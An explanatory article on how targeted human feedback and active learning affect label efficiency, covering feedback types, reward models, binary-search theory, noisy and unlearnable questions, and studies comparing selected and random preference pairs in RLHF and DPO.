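# Targeted human feedback in machine learning: when expert corrections speed up training, and what makes them good enough

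## What is targeted human feedback, and how is a speed-up measured?

Human-in-the-loop learning is a way of training machine-learning models in which people respond to a model's behaviour and developers use those responses to update the model, usually over many rounds. People may mark answers right or wrong, choose the better of two, rewrite a bad one, or take control of a robot that is about to drop something. Their time is expensive, so the idea that a little well-aimed, careful feedback does more than a lot of ordinary feedback is appealing. In *What is human-in-the-loop?*, an explainer on IBM's website, Stryker makes a typical version of this claim, that "targeted, high-quality human feedback" before, during and after training "accelerates learning". Stryker gives no evidence for it and combines several claims. Targeted and high-quality are different properties, and faster learning can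 mean using fewer labels, spending less money or taking fewer weeks. Stryker also acknowledges that human annotation is slow and costly, especially when the work needs a doctor or a lawyer.

### One round of learning from people

*Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (McEwen, Zhang and Stowell, 2026), a review of 164 studies on recognising animals in sound recordings and photographs, describes the stages of a round of feedback. The current model labels each item in an unlabelled pool, such as a million pictures from motion-triggered cameras, and gives a confidence for each guess. A selection rule then picks a batch for an expert to label. The model trains again on the new labels and all the earlier ones, and the next round begins. The rounds stop when the money runs out or when the model reaches a target on separate test data.

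Batches of 20 to 100 are common in that field. Asking one question at a time would make better use of each answer, because each question could depend on the previous answer, but retraining a large model after every answer is impractical. For commercial language models (programs that generate text piece by piece), a round can take far longer. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a typical contract in which a vendor delivers human judgments in weekly batches over six weeks. A small contract of this kind costs about $500,000.

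Human feedback is targeted when a person or an algorithm deliberately chooses what will be judged, when, or by whom. Active learning is a narrower case, in which the selection rule uses the model's own outputs to decide which cases people see. The feedback loop can also run without active learning, on cases drawn at random or on whatever people happen to notice.

### One wrong answer, six kinds of feedback

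*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, includes a useful example of a wrong answer. In a multiple-choice problem, a man would have gone 20 km further if he had walked at 14 km/h instead of 10 km/h, and the model had to work out how far he actually walked. The options were 50, 56, 70 and 80 km, and the correct answer is 50 km. The model set up the right equations, d = 10t and d + 20 = 14t, and correctly combined them into d + 20 = (7/5)d. It then subtracted d from both sides and wrote (3/5)d = 20 instead of (2/5)d = 20. This gave it 33.33 km, so it concluded that none of the options was correct.

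A person could respond in any of these ways:

| Form | What the person gives | What the model gets | What it costs the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | "Wrong" | A verdict on the whole answer | Checking the result |
| Score | "2 out of 5" | A verdict with a degree | Checking, then deciding how bad it is |
| Preference label | Picks another answer, which reaches 50 km, over this one | An order between two answers | Reading both |
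| Correction | Changes 3/5 to 2/5 and works on to 50 km | A better answer to imitate | Solving the problem |
| Intervention | Stops the model at the bad line and writes the right one | A better step at the moment of the error | Watching throughout, and knowing the right step |
| Critique | "Taking d from (7/5)d leaves (2/5)d. Redo it from there." | The place of the error, the reason and the repair | Finding the error and explaining it |

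Scores look more informative than bare labels, but people have to interpret the scale the same way. On a five-point scale that Lambert gives as an example, 1 means incorrect or unhelpful and 2 means partly correct but confusing or incomplete. The walking answer fits both descriptions, so two careful people could easily disagree about its score. This is one reason developers mostly collect comparisons.

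A preference label is limited because it only ranks answers against each other. Lambert points out that every answer in a comparison may be wrong and a model can still learn from the choice. Labels also vary in the effort they take. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a large project to collect preference labels, recorded between 10 seconds and 5 minutes per pair, at an estimated cost of $0.10 to $0.70. One label can take thirty times as long as another, which matters for any study that counts labels as if they were equal.

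Corrections take more effort to give, since recognising a good answer is far easier than writing one, but they also provide more information. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, define a correction as a change to a stretch of behaviour that improves it. Each correction therefore also provides a preference label, with the corrected version preferred to the original, and they train on corrections as preferences of this kind.

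An intervention is a correction that a person makes by taking control while the model is acting. In the walking problem, this only avoids the last few lines, but with a robot it may keep the glass from breaking. It is also informative when the person does nothing. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) note in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that silence from somebody who was free to comment can count as agreement. This assumes that the person was still watching.

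Critiques hold the most information but are the hardest feedback to train on. *Social Learning through Interactions with Other Agents* (2024) gives the example of a pupil who adds 18 and 17 and gets 25. Replying "Incorrect" or "35" addresses only that sum, whereas a reminder to carry the ten could help with every later sum of the kind. But a training algorithm needs numbers or target outputs, so something has to translate the prose into that form. A crude translator might only sort comments into negative, neutral and positive, which for the walking problem would discard the only useful part, the 2/5. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) uses "critique" differently, to mean a direct verdict on one piece of behaviour, often just good or bad, with no explanation.

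### Policies, reward models and RLHF

A policy is the model seen as a rule for choosing what to do or say in each situation. For a robot, the situation might be a camera image and the choice might be an arm movement. For a language model, the situation is the question plus what it has written so far, and the choice is the next fragment of text.

A policy produces too many answers during training for people to judge them all, so developers train a second model, the reward model, on human judgments to predict how good people would find an output. Lambert describes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in three steps: train a language model that can follow instructions, collect preference labels and fit a reward model to them, then let the policy generate answers and adjust it towards the ones that score well.

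The link between scores and choices is usually the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If the reward model gives answer A the score a and answer B the score b, then

P(person chooses A over B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

where exp(a) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power a. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. Scores of 2 and 1 give 0.73, and scores of 4 and 1 give 0.95. Only the difference counts, so 102 and 101 also give 0.73, and nothing in the formula marks the point at which an answer becomes good enough.

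Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the choices people made more probable. A choice that the model already gave a 95% probability shifts the gap between the two scores by only a tenth as much as one it gave 50%, so some questions might be more useful than others. To train the policy, Asghari and colleagues take the predicted probability that an answer beats its rival and subtract one half. An answer with a 0.73 chance gets a push of +0.23, and its rival gets −0.23. No person needs to look at either answer at this stage, so one human label can influence the grading of a great many answers, and a mistaken label can affect just as many.

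Targeted feedback works best when it covers answers the policy would still give. On-policy feedback is feedback on the current model's outputs rather than those of an older or different model. Once a policy has stopped writing 3/5 instead of 2/5, another label on that mistake teaches it little, and its new mistakes are still unlabelled. Lambert distinguishes a strict sense of the term, in which each update uses outputs from the latest version of the model, from a looser sense common in work on preference labels, in which outputs from the same family of models are enough. He also says that the need for on-policy data is not well documented, although several laboratories' training reports are consistent with it. Asghari and colleagues compare an offline method, which gathers all its labels on answers from the starting policy, with an online method, which updates the policy after every 64 questions.

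### Aim is one thing and quality another

There are four ways to aim feedback, and the taxonomy by Metz and colleagues, which draws on 141 papers, has a place for each:

- Which case. People can judge a random sample of the model's behaviour, or a rule can pick cases for them, such as problems on which the model gives a different answer each time.
- When. People can answer when the system asks, or speak up on their own initiative at the moment something goes wrong.
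- Which part of the output. A judgment can attach to one word, one step of reasoning or the whole answer.
- By whom. Anyone who remembers fractions can check the walking problem, but reviewing computer code takes a programmer.

The quality of feedback is separate from how well it is targeted. Feedback is of high quality if it is correct, the same person would give it again tomorrow, and other people agree with it. Researchers often measure agreement between people with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. A specialist can answer a well-chosen question carelessly, or spend ten careful minutes on a case the model already handles well.

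In practice, the targeting and quality of feedback overlap, especially in the choice of person, because people who hire an expert usually want a judge who is both different and more accurate. Metz and colleagues list informativeness among their seven qualities of feedback, but how informative an answer is depends at least as much on the question as on the care taken in answering it.

Studies often change both which examples are labelled and who labels them. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (joejoe1313, 2025), a blog summary of a widely shared Google result, describes one such case. A language model first roughly labels a large pool of examples. An algorithm then finds the confusing cases, where examples labelled positive and negative overlap, and only those go to human experts. The model trains on the experts' labels and the cycle repeats. The reported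 result is a cut in training data of up to 10,000 times. This may have come mainly from choosing borderline cases or from the experts' accuracy. To find out, one would also need to test experts labelling random cases and ordinary workers labelling borderline ones.

### What "faster" can mean

Label efficiency is the number of labels a baseline needs divided by the number a method needs to reach the same performance. Many papers instead report the percentage of labels saved. McEwen and colleagues found seven wildlife studies that compared their method with random selection and reported a saving. The mean saving was 64% and the largest was 89%, equivalent to label efficiencies of about 2.8 and 9.

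Higher performance at a fixed budget is a different measure from label efficiency. If accuracy is plotted against the number of labels for both the method and the baseline, label efficiency reflects the horizontal distance between the curves, and the gain at a fixed budget is the vertical distance. Where the curves flatten, a high label efficiency can correspond to a small gain in accuracy. Suppose the baseline rises from 90% accuracy at 10,000 labels to 91% at 100,000. A method that reaches 91% with 10,000 labels has a label efficiency of 10, but it improves accuracy by only one percentage point. The choice of target can therefore make the same method look much better or worse. The pool also matters. McEwen and colleagues warn that savings above 99% on huge camera archives may be due as much to near-duplicate pictures as to clever selection.

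Neither measure accounts for the price of labels. Suppose 1,000 expert labels at $50 each bring a model to the same performance as 10,000 ordinary labels at $2 each. Label efficiency is 10, but the expert labels cost $50,000 in total and the ordinary ones cost $20,000. Expert labels save money only if label efficiency exceeds the ratio of the two prices, which is 25 here. At a label efficiency of 10, each expert label would have to cost less than $20.

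The real price of labels can be higher or lower than the nominal price. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of whether "they" in a text means one person or several, had to disregard 23 of its 41 crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. The nominal price was $40.98 per 100 examples, but 100 correctly labelled examples cost $59.82. If the buyer in the example above had to throw away half of the ordinary labels, 10,000 usable ones would cost $40,000, and most of their price advantage would be gone.

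Ordinary labels need not come from people. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) puts the cost of labelling one example at about £0.41 for three crowdworkers, about $0.36 for a top commercial language model and at most about $0.0025 for a model run on the researchers' own machines. If a $0.36 machine label is as good as an ordinary human one, a $50 expert label would need a label efficiency of about 139 to pay for itself. This favours using people only where machine labels fail. Lambert similarly reports research in which difficult cases go to humans and most of the rest go to AI.

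Training time is another quantity, and it includes both labeling time and computing time. In the sentiment study, crowdworkers finished each job within two days, while students took several weeks. Two specialists with other duties may need a month to provide 1,000 labels, while a hundred crowdworkers can split 10,000 among themselves and finish quickly. Asghari and colleagues note that collecting new labels and retraining more often improves the result, but that retraining from scratch each time takes a lot of computation, so they adjust the existing models slightly after each batch.

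### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Two ways of collecting feedback should be compared using the same starting model, pool of cases and final test. *A Cross-Domain Benchmark for Active Learning* (2024) adds that the two runs should share their random starting weights, the state of the routine that adjusts those weights, and the way training examples are drawn into batches. Its authors suspect that loose control of these factors helps explain why papers on active learning keep contradicting one another. Asghari and colleagues keep the main conditions constant by starting every method with the same nine-billion-parameter model, using the same 200,000 training questions and scoring the results with the same judge on 1,000 unseen questions. That judge is a reward model standing in for people, so the experiment can count labels but can't measure human effort.

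The natural baseline for choosing cases is random selection, and one random run is not enough. McEwen and colleagues cite differences of up to 13% between published results for random selection on the same data with the same settings, larger than many of the gains papers report. Random selection can also be hard to beat. *Survey of Active Learning Hyperparameters* (2025) describes one large comparison in which it beat most selection strategies in 89% of the experiments.

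The total should also include test labels. Active learning deliberately collects an unrepresentative set of labels, usually full of hard cases, so testing a model on them will overstate its error rate. Someone has to label a separate, representative set for testing. If both sides of the earlier example need 500 test labels, the totals become 10,500 and 1,500, and the ratio drops from 10 to 7. McEwen and colleagues found that studies in their field almost never count these labels.

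They also recommend measuring labeling effort in expert time, because a rule that selects cases the model is uncertain about tends to select cases that are hard for people too. An expert can confirm a clear call from a familiar bird in seconds, but may need to analyze an ambiguous one at length, and sometimes gives up and skips it. If the selected cases take three times as long to label as random ones, a label efficiency of 10 falls to about 3.3 when measured in hours of work.

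## Why can a few chosen questions teach more than many random ones?

As training goes on, the answers to most random questions can be inferred from earlier answers. The standard illustration has only one number to learn. Suppose a machine scores tomatoes for redness from 0 to 1, and an expert calls a tomato ripe if its redness is above some cut-off. The model has to find the cut-off from the expert's answers. Dasgupta, in *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* (2005), works through the abstract version, in which points lie on a line and everything to the right of an unknown threshold is positive.

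Suppose a model is learning the redness cut-off between unripe and ripe tomatoes, and an expert labels tomatoes at random. After 100 labels, about 2% of all tomatoes typically fall between the reddest one labeled unripe and the palest one labeled ripe. The cut-off lies somewhere in that gap, and only a tomato from the gap can help the model locate it more precisely, so the next random label has about a 2% chance of being useful. That chance shrinks as the gap narrows. Getting the error rate below ε takes on the order of 1/ε random labels, or about 1,000 for an error rate of 0.001.

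If 1,000 unlabelled tomatoes are lined up from palest to reddest, there are 1,001 places where unripe could turn to ripe, counting both ends. The expert checks the 500th tomato. If it is ripe, so is every redder one, and the search moves to the paler half. Ten such answers can distinguish 2^10 = 1,024 possibilities, which is enough to label all 1,000 tomatoes. In general, finding a cutoff like this with an error rate of about ε takes about log2(1/ε) chosen labels, compared with about 1/ε random ones.

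Random questions need about 100 times as many labels as chosen ones here, and the gap grows with the accuracy required. For an error of one in a million, random questions need a million labels and chosen ones need 20. MIT's lecture notes *Growing or Compressing Datasets* show a run in which chosen questions came close to the boundary in about 6 steps, while random ones took nearly 100.

This result assumes that the expert never makes a mistake and that a single level of redness separates ripe tomatoes from unripe ones. Somebody also has to collect all 1,000 tomatoes, even though the expert looks at only ten.

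The search also needs each answer before it can choose the next question. *Active Learning Polynomial Threshold Functions* (2022) measures this dependence by counting the rounds in which the algorithm sends questions, where a single round amounts to ordinary passive learning. With two rounds, the expert could label 31 evenly spaced tomatoes and then 31 more inside the remaining gap. Those 62 labels are six times as many as the full search needs but still far fewer than 1,000, so a few large batches can keep much of the benefit.

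### How an algorithm picks its questions

Photographs and essays have no natural order, so a selection rule has to score each case using the model's own predictions. The simplest rule, uncertainty sampling, picks the cases with the highest entropy:

H = −Σ p log2 p

where p is the probability the model gives to each possible answer and the sum runs over all the answers. Two answers at 50% each give an entropy of 1 bit, a 90/10 split gives 0.47 bits and complete certainty gives 0. In the tomato problem, a sensible model is at 50% in the middle of the gap, so uncertainty sampling carries out the binary search.

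Another approach, query by committee, uses an ensemble, meaning several models that all fit the labels so far but disagree on some other cases. Each model predicts a label for every unlabelled case, and the expert labels the case where the predictions are most evenly split. A simpler version picks any case on which the models disagree. In the tomato example, the simpler version would take only about 14 questions instead of 10.

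The loss from poorly chosen questions can be much larger. Price and Zhou (2023) give an example in *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning*. With 1,024 candidate rules, the answers to ten of the cases spell out the number of the correct rule in binary, so those ten identify it. The answers to another 1,024 cases spell out the same number in a very inefficient code. The candidates disagree on every case, so an algorithm that picks at random among cases where they disagree would ask nearly 100 questions, on average, before it reached one of the ten good ones.

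Diversity rules keep a batch from filling up with similar cases. The 50 most uncertain photographs may be near-copies of the same scene, and after the first is labelled, labelling the other 49 adds little. The MIT notes describe a method that spreads the labels out so that no unlabelled case is far from a labelled one. Used alone, this method uses labels in regions where the model is already accurate, so many methods combine diversity with uncertainty.

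The most principled rule for choosing questions is expected information gain, which the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed in 1956. It estimates how much, on average, an answer would reduce uncertainty about which model is right. *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022) explains that this quantity is the same as a probabilistic measure of disagreement within a committee.

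### An uncertain answer can teach nothing

Suppose every model in an ensemble predicts a 50% chance that a tomato is ripe. Uncertainty sampling gives this tomato the highest possible score, but the answer is no evidence for one model over another because they all gave it the same probability.

Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, write the information gain as

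I[y; θ | x, D] = H[y | x, D] − E_θ H[y | x, θ]

Here x is the case, y is the unknown answer, D is the labels collected so far, and θ is the settings of one ensemble member. The first term is the entropy of the ensemble's average prediction. The second is the average of the members' own entropies, where E_θ means an average over members. The formula takes the total uncertainty and subtracts the part that would remain even if one knew which member was right.

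Four ensembles with the same average prediction show the difference:

| Members' predictions that the tomato is ripe | Entropy of the average | Average entropy of the members | Information gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Half 60%, half 40% | 1 bit | 0.97 bits | 0.03 bits |
| Half 90%, half 10% | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Half 100%, half 0% | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |

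For the third row, each member's entropy is −0.9 log2(0.9) − 0.1 log2(0.1) = 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469 bits, and 1 − 0.469 = 0.531. Bayes' rule gives the same result. Before the answer, the two camps are equally credible, so the uncertainty about which camp is right is 1 bit. If the expert says "ripe", the credibility of the 90% camp rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and the uncertainty falls to 0.469 bits, a drop of 0.531.

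Uncertainty sampling gives all of these rows the same score. A committee that only counts votes scores the last three equally, although an answer in the third row is worth about 18 times as much as one in the second. *Galaxy Zoo* (2019), which applied the rule to images of galaxies, describes the ideal case as confident disagreement between possible models.

The distinction matters for preference labels too. A reward model may predict a 50% chance that a person prefers answer A either because the two answers are equally good or because the labels so far don't settle which is better. Houlsby and colleagues extend their method to choices between pairs, where the same subtraction separates the two cases.

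The formula also takes little computation. Measuring the drop in uncertainty directly would mean updating the model once for each possible answer to each candidate case. The rearranged version needs only the existing ensemble's predictions.

Houlsby and colleagues compared this rule with random selection and seven other methods. On an artificial dataset with a block of noisy points along the boundary, pure uncertainty and vote counting both did badly. But on many of the real datasets, pure uncertainty did as well as their rule, which the researchers took as a sign that those datasets had little noise. Their rule sometimes chose poorly at the very start, when the model had too little data to estimate its uncertainty well, so they suggest picking the first few cases at random.

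### When the cases that matter are rare

A small change to the tomato problem removes the advantage of choosing questions. Suppose very red tomatoes are overripe, so the good ones lie in a window of redness with a lower and an upper edge. If the window holds only 0.1% of tomatoes, there are 1,000 separate places it could be, and each "not good" answer rules out just one. A 50% chance of finding the window takes about 500 questions. Dasgupta proves that no rule for choosing questions can avoid this, because every available question is likely to reveal little.

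A wide window is easier to find. If 30% of tomatoes are good, the developer will find one after about three or four random questions, and two binary searches can then locate the edges with about 20 more. Dasgupta found the same range for straight boundaries in two dimensions, where the number of labels needed varies from log(1/ε) to 1/ε depending on the true boundary. The developer can't know in advance which case applies.

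*Activized Learning* (Hanneke, 2012) proves that, without noise, any passive learning algorithm has an active counterpart that eventually needs fewer labels for every nontrivial target. This is consistent with the previous result because "eventually" refers to very low error rates. With a 0.1% window, active learning has no advantage at a permitted error of 0.1%. At a permitted error of 0.001%, random labelling takes about 100,000 labels, while an active learner needs about 1,000 to find the window and 34 to locate its edges.

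A person can also shorten the search for the window of good tomatoes by providing one good tomato. *Search Improves Label for Active Learning* (2016) studies algorithms that can ask for labels and for counterexamples to their current rules. It shows that, for problems like this one, asking for both can be exponentially more powerful than asking for labels alone. This is a good argument for letting people report rare failures when they notice them, because an algorithm that has never seen a certain kind of failure has little basis for asking about it.

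### Wrong answers

Binary search is also sensitive to wrong answers. Suppose the first 700 tomatoes in the line are unripe, but the expert calls the 500th one ripe. The search then looks only at the paler half, so even if the expert answers the nine remaining questions correctly, the model will call about 200 unripe tomatoes ripe. The same mistake among 1,000 random labels would barely move the cut-off.

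If labelling errors are random, the algorithm can correct for them by repeating its questions. *Near-Polynomially Competitive Active Logistic Regression* (2025) describes a binary search that asks about each midpoint several times and discards half the range only when one answer has a clear majority. It needs little more than log N labels, while random labelling needs on the order of N. Random errors therefore need not eliminate an exponential saving, provided the right answer is clearly the more common one for each case.

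Repeating a question doesn't help with systematic errors, since an expert who misjudges one variety of tomato will probably misjudge it again. Price and Zhou's algorithm multiplies a rule's weight by about 0.82 each time an answer contradicts the rule, but never rejects it outright. It also spreads its questions over many informative cases, in case the expert is wrong about the most informative one.

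Even so, there is a floor. Price and Zhou cite a lower bound on the order of

d η² / ε²

labels, where η is the error rate of the best rule available, ε is the extra error allowed on top of that, and d measures how flexible the family of rules is (d = 1 for a single cut-off). If the best cut-off disagrees with 10% of the expert's answers, getting within one percentage point of it takes on the order of 100 labels. Getting within a tenth of a point takes on the order of 10,000. The logarithm has gone.

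Researchers have disagreed about how much advantage is left. Zhu (2023), in the doctoral dissertation *Interactive Machine Learning*, summarises the classical view that active learning offers no improvement when noise is high. Hanneke (2025), in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning*, proves that the leading term in the number of labels is always smaller than for random labelling, by a factor proportional to η. Ignoring constants, a 10% error rate would leave about a tenfold saving, and a 40% error rate a twofold or threefold one. Both statements can be true because the classical analysis covers how the number of labels grows as ε shrinks and ignores constant factors. A tenfold saving is valuable to someone paying experts, though it is far smaller than binary search suggests.

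People may also mislabel chosen questions more often than random ones, since cases near the boundary tend to be hard for people too. Zhu shows that one way around this is to let the model decline to answer, with a penalty slightly smaller than that for guessing. This restores the exponential saving without assuming low noise, because the algorithm no longer has to request labels for cases where the answer is nearly random.

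### Biased samples and unlearnable questions

Chosen questions can also favor a bad rule for a while. Price and Zhou give an example with eight cases whose true labels are 0000 1111. Rule A answers 1 every time and starts with 90% of the weight. Rule B answers 1111 0000 and has nearly all the rest. Rule C answers 0000 1110, which is wrong only once, but it starts with a weight of one in a million. The algorithm asks about the last four cases, where A and B differ. A is right on all four and C makes its one mistake there, so C can lose weight relative to A, even though A is wrong on all of the first four cases. Random questions would soon reveal those errors. The algorithm recovers in this example because it asks about cases where A and C differ once B has lost its weight, but a project that runs out of money before then is left with A.

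Unrepresentative labels make a separate test set necessary. They also bias training, because it usually reduces a model's average loss, a measure of how wrong it is, over the labelled cases. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021) points out that most work on active learning with neural networks ignores this bias. Reweighting the cases can correct it, but *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not* (2021) explains why the correction may not improve the model. Difficult cases raise the estimated loss, while overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples too closely, lowers it. The two errors partly cancel, so removing one can leave the model no better off.

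*Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) reports a well-known case in which unlearnable questions did more damage. It tested eight selection methods with five models on four datasets of questions about pictures. The methods did about as well as random selection, and sometimes worse. Changing the starting labels from 5% to 50% of the pool didn't alter that.

To find out why, the researchers trained a model on the whole pool and recorded its confidence in the correct answer to each question throughout training. For 25–30% of the questions, confidence stayed low. Some of these questions required reading text in the picture, such as the first word written on a black car. Others needed outside knowledge or had several right answers, such as "What is on the shelf?". The models of the time couldn't learn to answer these questions and remained uncertain about them, so the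 selection rules kept picking them. Random selection picked them only in proportion to their share of the pool, so it reached the learnable questions sooner.

The information-gain rule also failed. In principle it should skip questions whose answers are arbitrary, but it relied on an approximate ensemble whose models made different predictions on questions that none of them could learn to answer. The formula measures how much an answer would teach an ideal learner whose candidate rules include the right one.

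When Karamcheti and colleagues removed half of the pool, mostly these outliers, the selection methods needed only a third to a half as many labels as random selection to reach the same accuracy. The gain was smaller when they removed a quarter of the pool, and smaller still when they removed a tenth. This strongly supports their diagnosis, but it isn't a practical method, because they needed labels for the entire pool to identify the outliers. Which questions count as outliers also depends on the model. Newer models can read text in photographs, so some of those questions would now be worth asking. One dataset also left little room for improvement, since labelling the second half of its pool raised accuracy by only 2%.

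### When theory predicts a gain

Dasgupta's splitting index measures how much well-chosen questions can help. It is based on all the pairs of rules that still fit the answers but differ on more than a fraction ε of cases. A question is good if either answer would rule out at least one rule in each of a large share of these pairs. If that share is ρ, the number of labels needed grows roughly as 1/ρ. The share is one half for the tomato cut-off but only about ε for the rare window, where choosing questions is no better than random labelling.

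The good questions must also be in the pool. If they make up a share τ of all cases, the number of unlabelled cases needed grows as 1/τ. *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (Sharma, 2026) compares choosing questions from a pool with inventing them freely. For rules that add up weighted features and answer by the sign of the total, a large enough pool is nearly as good if its cases point in every direction and don't concentrate on any one plane through the origin. If either condition fails, some pools require on the order of 1/ε labels however large they grow, while invented questions require only log(1/ε). With three or more features, no pool size fixed in advance is enough for every distribution that meets both conditions.

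Theory predicts that chosen questions need exponentially fewer answers than random ones when each answer can eliminate a fixed share of the remaining candidate rules and the pool contains cases that do this. The right rule must also be among the candidates, and the expert must be either reliably right or wrong only at random and less than half the time. The algorithm needs several rounds of questions and a measure of uncertainty that separates what more labels could settle from what they couldn't. If the expert's errors are systematic, the predicted saving drops to a constant factor, which shrinks as the error rate rises. If the important failures are about as rare as the error one is willing to tolerate, choosing questions gives no advantage until somebody finds an example of one.

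## Does choosing the questions cut the labels that language models need?

Developers collecting preference labels for a language model can choose the prompts (questions or instructions) and which two answers to each prompt a person compares. The choice of answers matters because sixteen answers to one prompt make 120 possible pairs, some of which differ only in wording. Researchers have tested several rules for finding the useful pairs. Their results range from a tenfold reduction in labels to models that did worse than those trained on random pairs.

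### A tenfold saving with simulated judges

Asghari and colleagues compared four ways of training their nine-billion-parameter Gemma model, which could already follow instructions, on prompts about subjects such as writing, coding and science:

- Offline RLHF collects every label on answers from the starting model, then fits a reward model, then trains the policy.
- Periodic RLHF works in stages. After every 25,600 labels it retrains both models from their starting points on all the labels so far, and the new policy writes the next answers.
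- Online RLHF adjusts both models slightly after every 64 labels. The current policy writes sixteen answers to each prompt, and the judge compares two of them picked at random.
- Selective RLHF, which the paper calls information-directed exploration, is online RLHF with a rule that picks the two answers.

The rule uses an ensemble of 100 small networks, which share the main body of the reward model and add well under 5% to its size. Each network predicts the probability that one answer will beat another, and the rule picks the pair for which the 100 predictions vary most. The variance is 0 if every prediction is 50%, 0.01 if half are 60% and half are 40%, and 0.16 if half are 90% and half are 10%. Variance ranks these cases in the same order as information gain does, and the rule skips pairs for which every network predicts about 50%.

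The selected pairs tend to differ in meaning. In one example, the task was to classify the sentiment of a remark about the water in fruit and vegetables as positive or negative. The answers "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." formed the pair with the least variance, and "positive" and "Neutral" formed the pair with the most. Only a choice between "positive" and "Neutral" would help the reward model learn how people read the remark.

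Selective RLHF used fewer than 20,000 labels to match the win rate that offline RLHF reached with 200,000. The win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers the trained model's answer to the starting model's.

The paper also gives a figure of 1,000 times, but this is a projection. Asghari and colleagues fitted the win rates of selective and offline RLHF with a curve of the form

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 (n/a)^(−b)

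where n is the number of labels, a is the number at which the win rate would be 50%, and b sets how quickly it climbs towards 100%. They extended the curves until selective RLHF with a million labels matched offline RLHF with a billion, which is 5,000 times as many as the offline method received in the experiment. For the gain to grow from 10 at 20,000 labels to 1,000 at a million, b must be about 2.2 times as large for selective RLHF as for offline RLHF. If that ratio were 1.8, the projected gain would be about 230. Both curves would also have to keep their shape far beyond the data.

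The tenfold gain was measured with a reward model standing in for people, which limits what it means. This simulator was built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices. It made each choice at random, with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry model, so its inconsistencies were random. People also make systematic errors, which active learning is less effective against. Because the simulator also scored the finished models, the experiment measured how efficiently each method learned the simulator's preferences.

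### How much came from choosing the pairs

Offline and selective RLHF differ in much more than the choice of pairs to label. Selective RLHF collects labels on the current policy's answers. It also trains the policy on the answers that the reward model scores highest and lowest of the sixteen, while the offline method uses random pairs.

It also adds a small positive constant, which the researchers call an affirmative nudge, to every training signal. Without the nudge, the performance of online methods rose and then collapsed. With a nudge of 0.05, the signal for an answer with a 73% chance of winning would be +0.28 instead of +0.23, and the signal for its rival would be −0.18 instead of −0.23.

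Online RLHF shares all these features, so it is the right control for the effect of selection. The two methods use slightly different final layers in the reward model, but the larger layers did not help the other methods. Asghari and colleagues plot the curve for online RLHF but do not state its label efficiency. They say only that all three alternatives did much better than offline RLHF, and that online learning and selection each bring enormous gains.

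Gains in label efficiency multiply when they are measured at the same win rate. Suppose, for illustration, that offline RLHF needed 200,000 labels to reach a given win rate, online RLHF 60,000 and selective RLHF 20,000. Continual updating would then account for a 3.3-fold saving and selection for a threefold one. The tenfold figure is also a product of this kind, so targeting alone accounts for less than a tenfold saving. Asghari and colleagues put the gains from active selection in earlier work, which used a narrower range of prompts, at two- to fivefold.

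The selection rule was also limited to choosing among the answers to each prompt, so the judge compared a pair for every prompt, including those the model already handled well. Choosing prompts as well, which the researchers list as future work, might save more labels.

### A test that random pairs mostly won

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a popular alternative to RLHF that does without a separate reward model. It takes each labelled pair and adjusts the policy so that the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. The policy then has an implicit reward for any answer y to a prompt x,

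r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

where π is the probability that the current policy gives the answer, π_ref is the probability that the starting model gave it, and β is a constant. An answer that has become more likely during training has a positive reward.

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared random pairs with selected ones, using an online version of DPO in which the current policy writes the answers. Their selection rule keeps the prompts for which the policy's answers have the highest entropy, then takes the pairs from those prompts with the widest gap in implicit reward. They trained four models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters to be harmless, to be helpful or to follow instructions. The labels came from AI judges: a weak reward model called DeBERTa, a strong one from the Skywork-Reward-V2 project, a safety model called Beaver and three versions of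 OpenAI's GPT-5.

Random pairs gave a higher average win rate than selected pairs in 17 of the 27 reported combinations of task, judge and model, including all six with GPT-5 judges. Among those six, the gap was widest for Qwen3-1.7B on harmlessness, where random pairs led to a win rate of 85% and selected pairs to 66%. When Qwen2.5-7B learned to follow instructions from the full GPT-5, the win rates were 55% with random pairs and 49% with selected pairs, which is slightly worse than leaving the model alone.

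Selection was also slow. One cycle of writing answers, choosing pairs and updating the policy took 181 seconds with the rule and 9 seconds without it, a 20.2-fold difference. How much this matters depends on the price of a label. At an assumed $4 an hour for the processor, the extra 172 seconds add about 19 cents to the cost of each batch of labels. Human preference labels in the Skywork-Reward-V2 project cost an estimated 10 to 70 cents each, so a rule that saved two labels per batch would cover that cost. If a small reward model supplies the labels almost for free, the slowdown is hard to justify even if selection reduces the number of labels needed.

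The overhead also depends on the method. Asghari and colleagues' version of online RLHF already generates sixteen answers to each prompt, so their rule only adds the small networks and a step to compare the networks' predictions.

Selection did sometimes prevent a collapse in performance on knowledge and reasoning. Oh and colleagues tested each trained model on seven standard benchmarks of these abilities. When they trained Gemma-2B for harmlessness with Beaver as the judge, its accuracy fell by an average of 9.6 percentage points with random pairs and hardly changed with selected ones. The standard deviation across the three random runs was 15.9 points, roughly what two normal runs and one very bad one would give. With DeBERTa as the judge, the average losses were 12.4 points for random pairs and 0.4 for selected ones.

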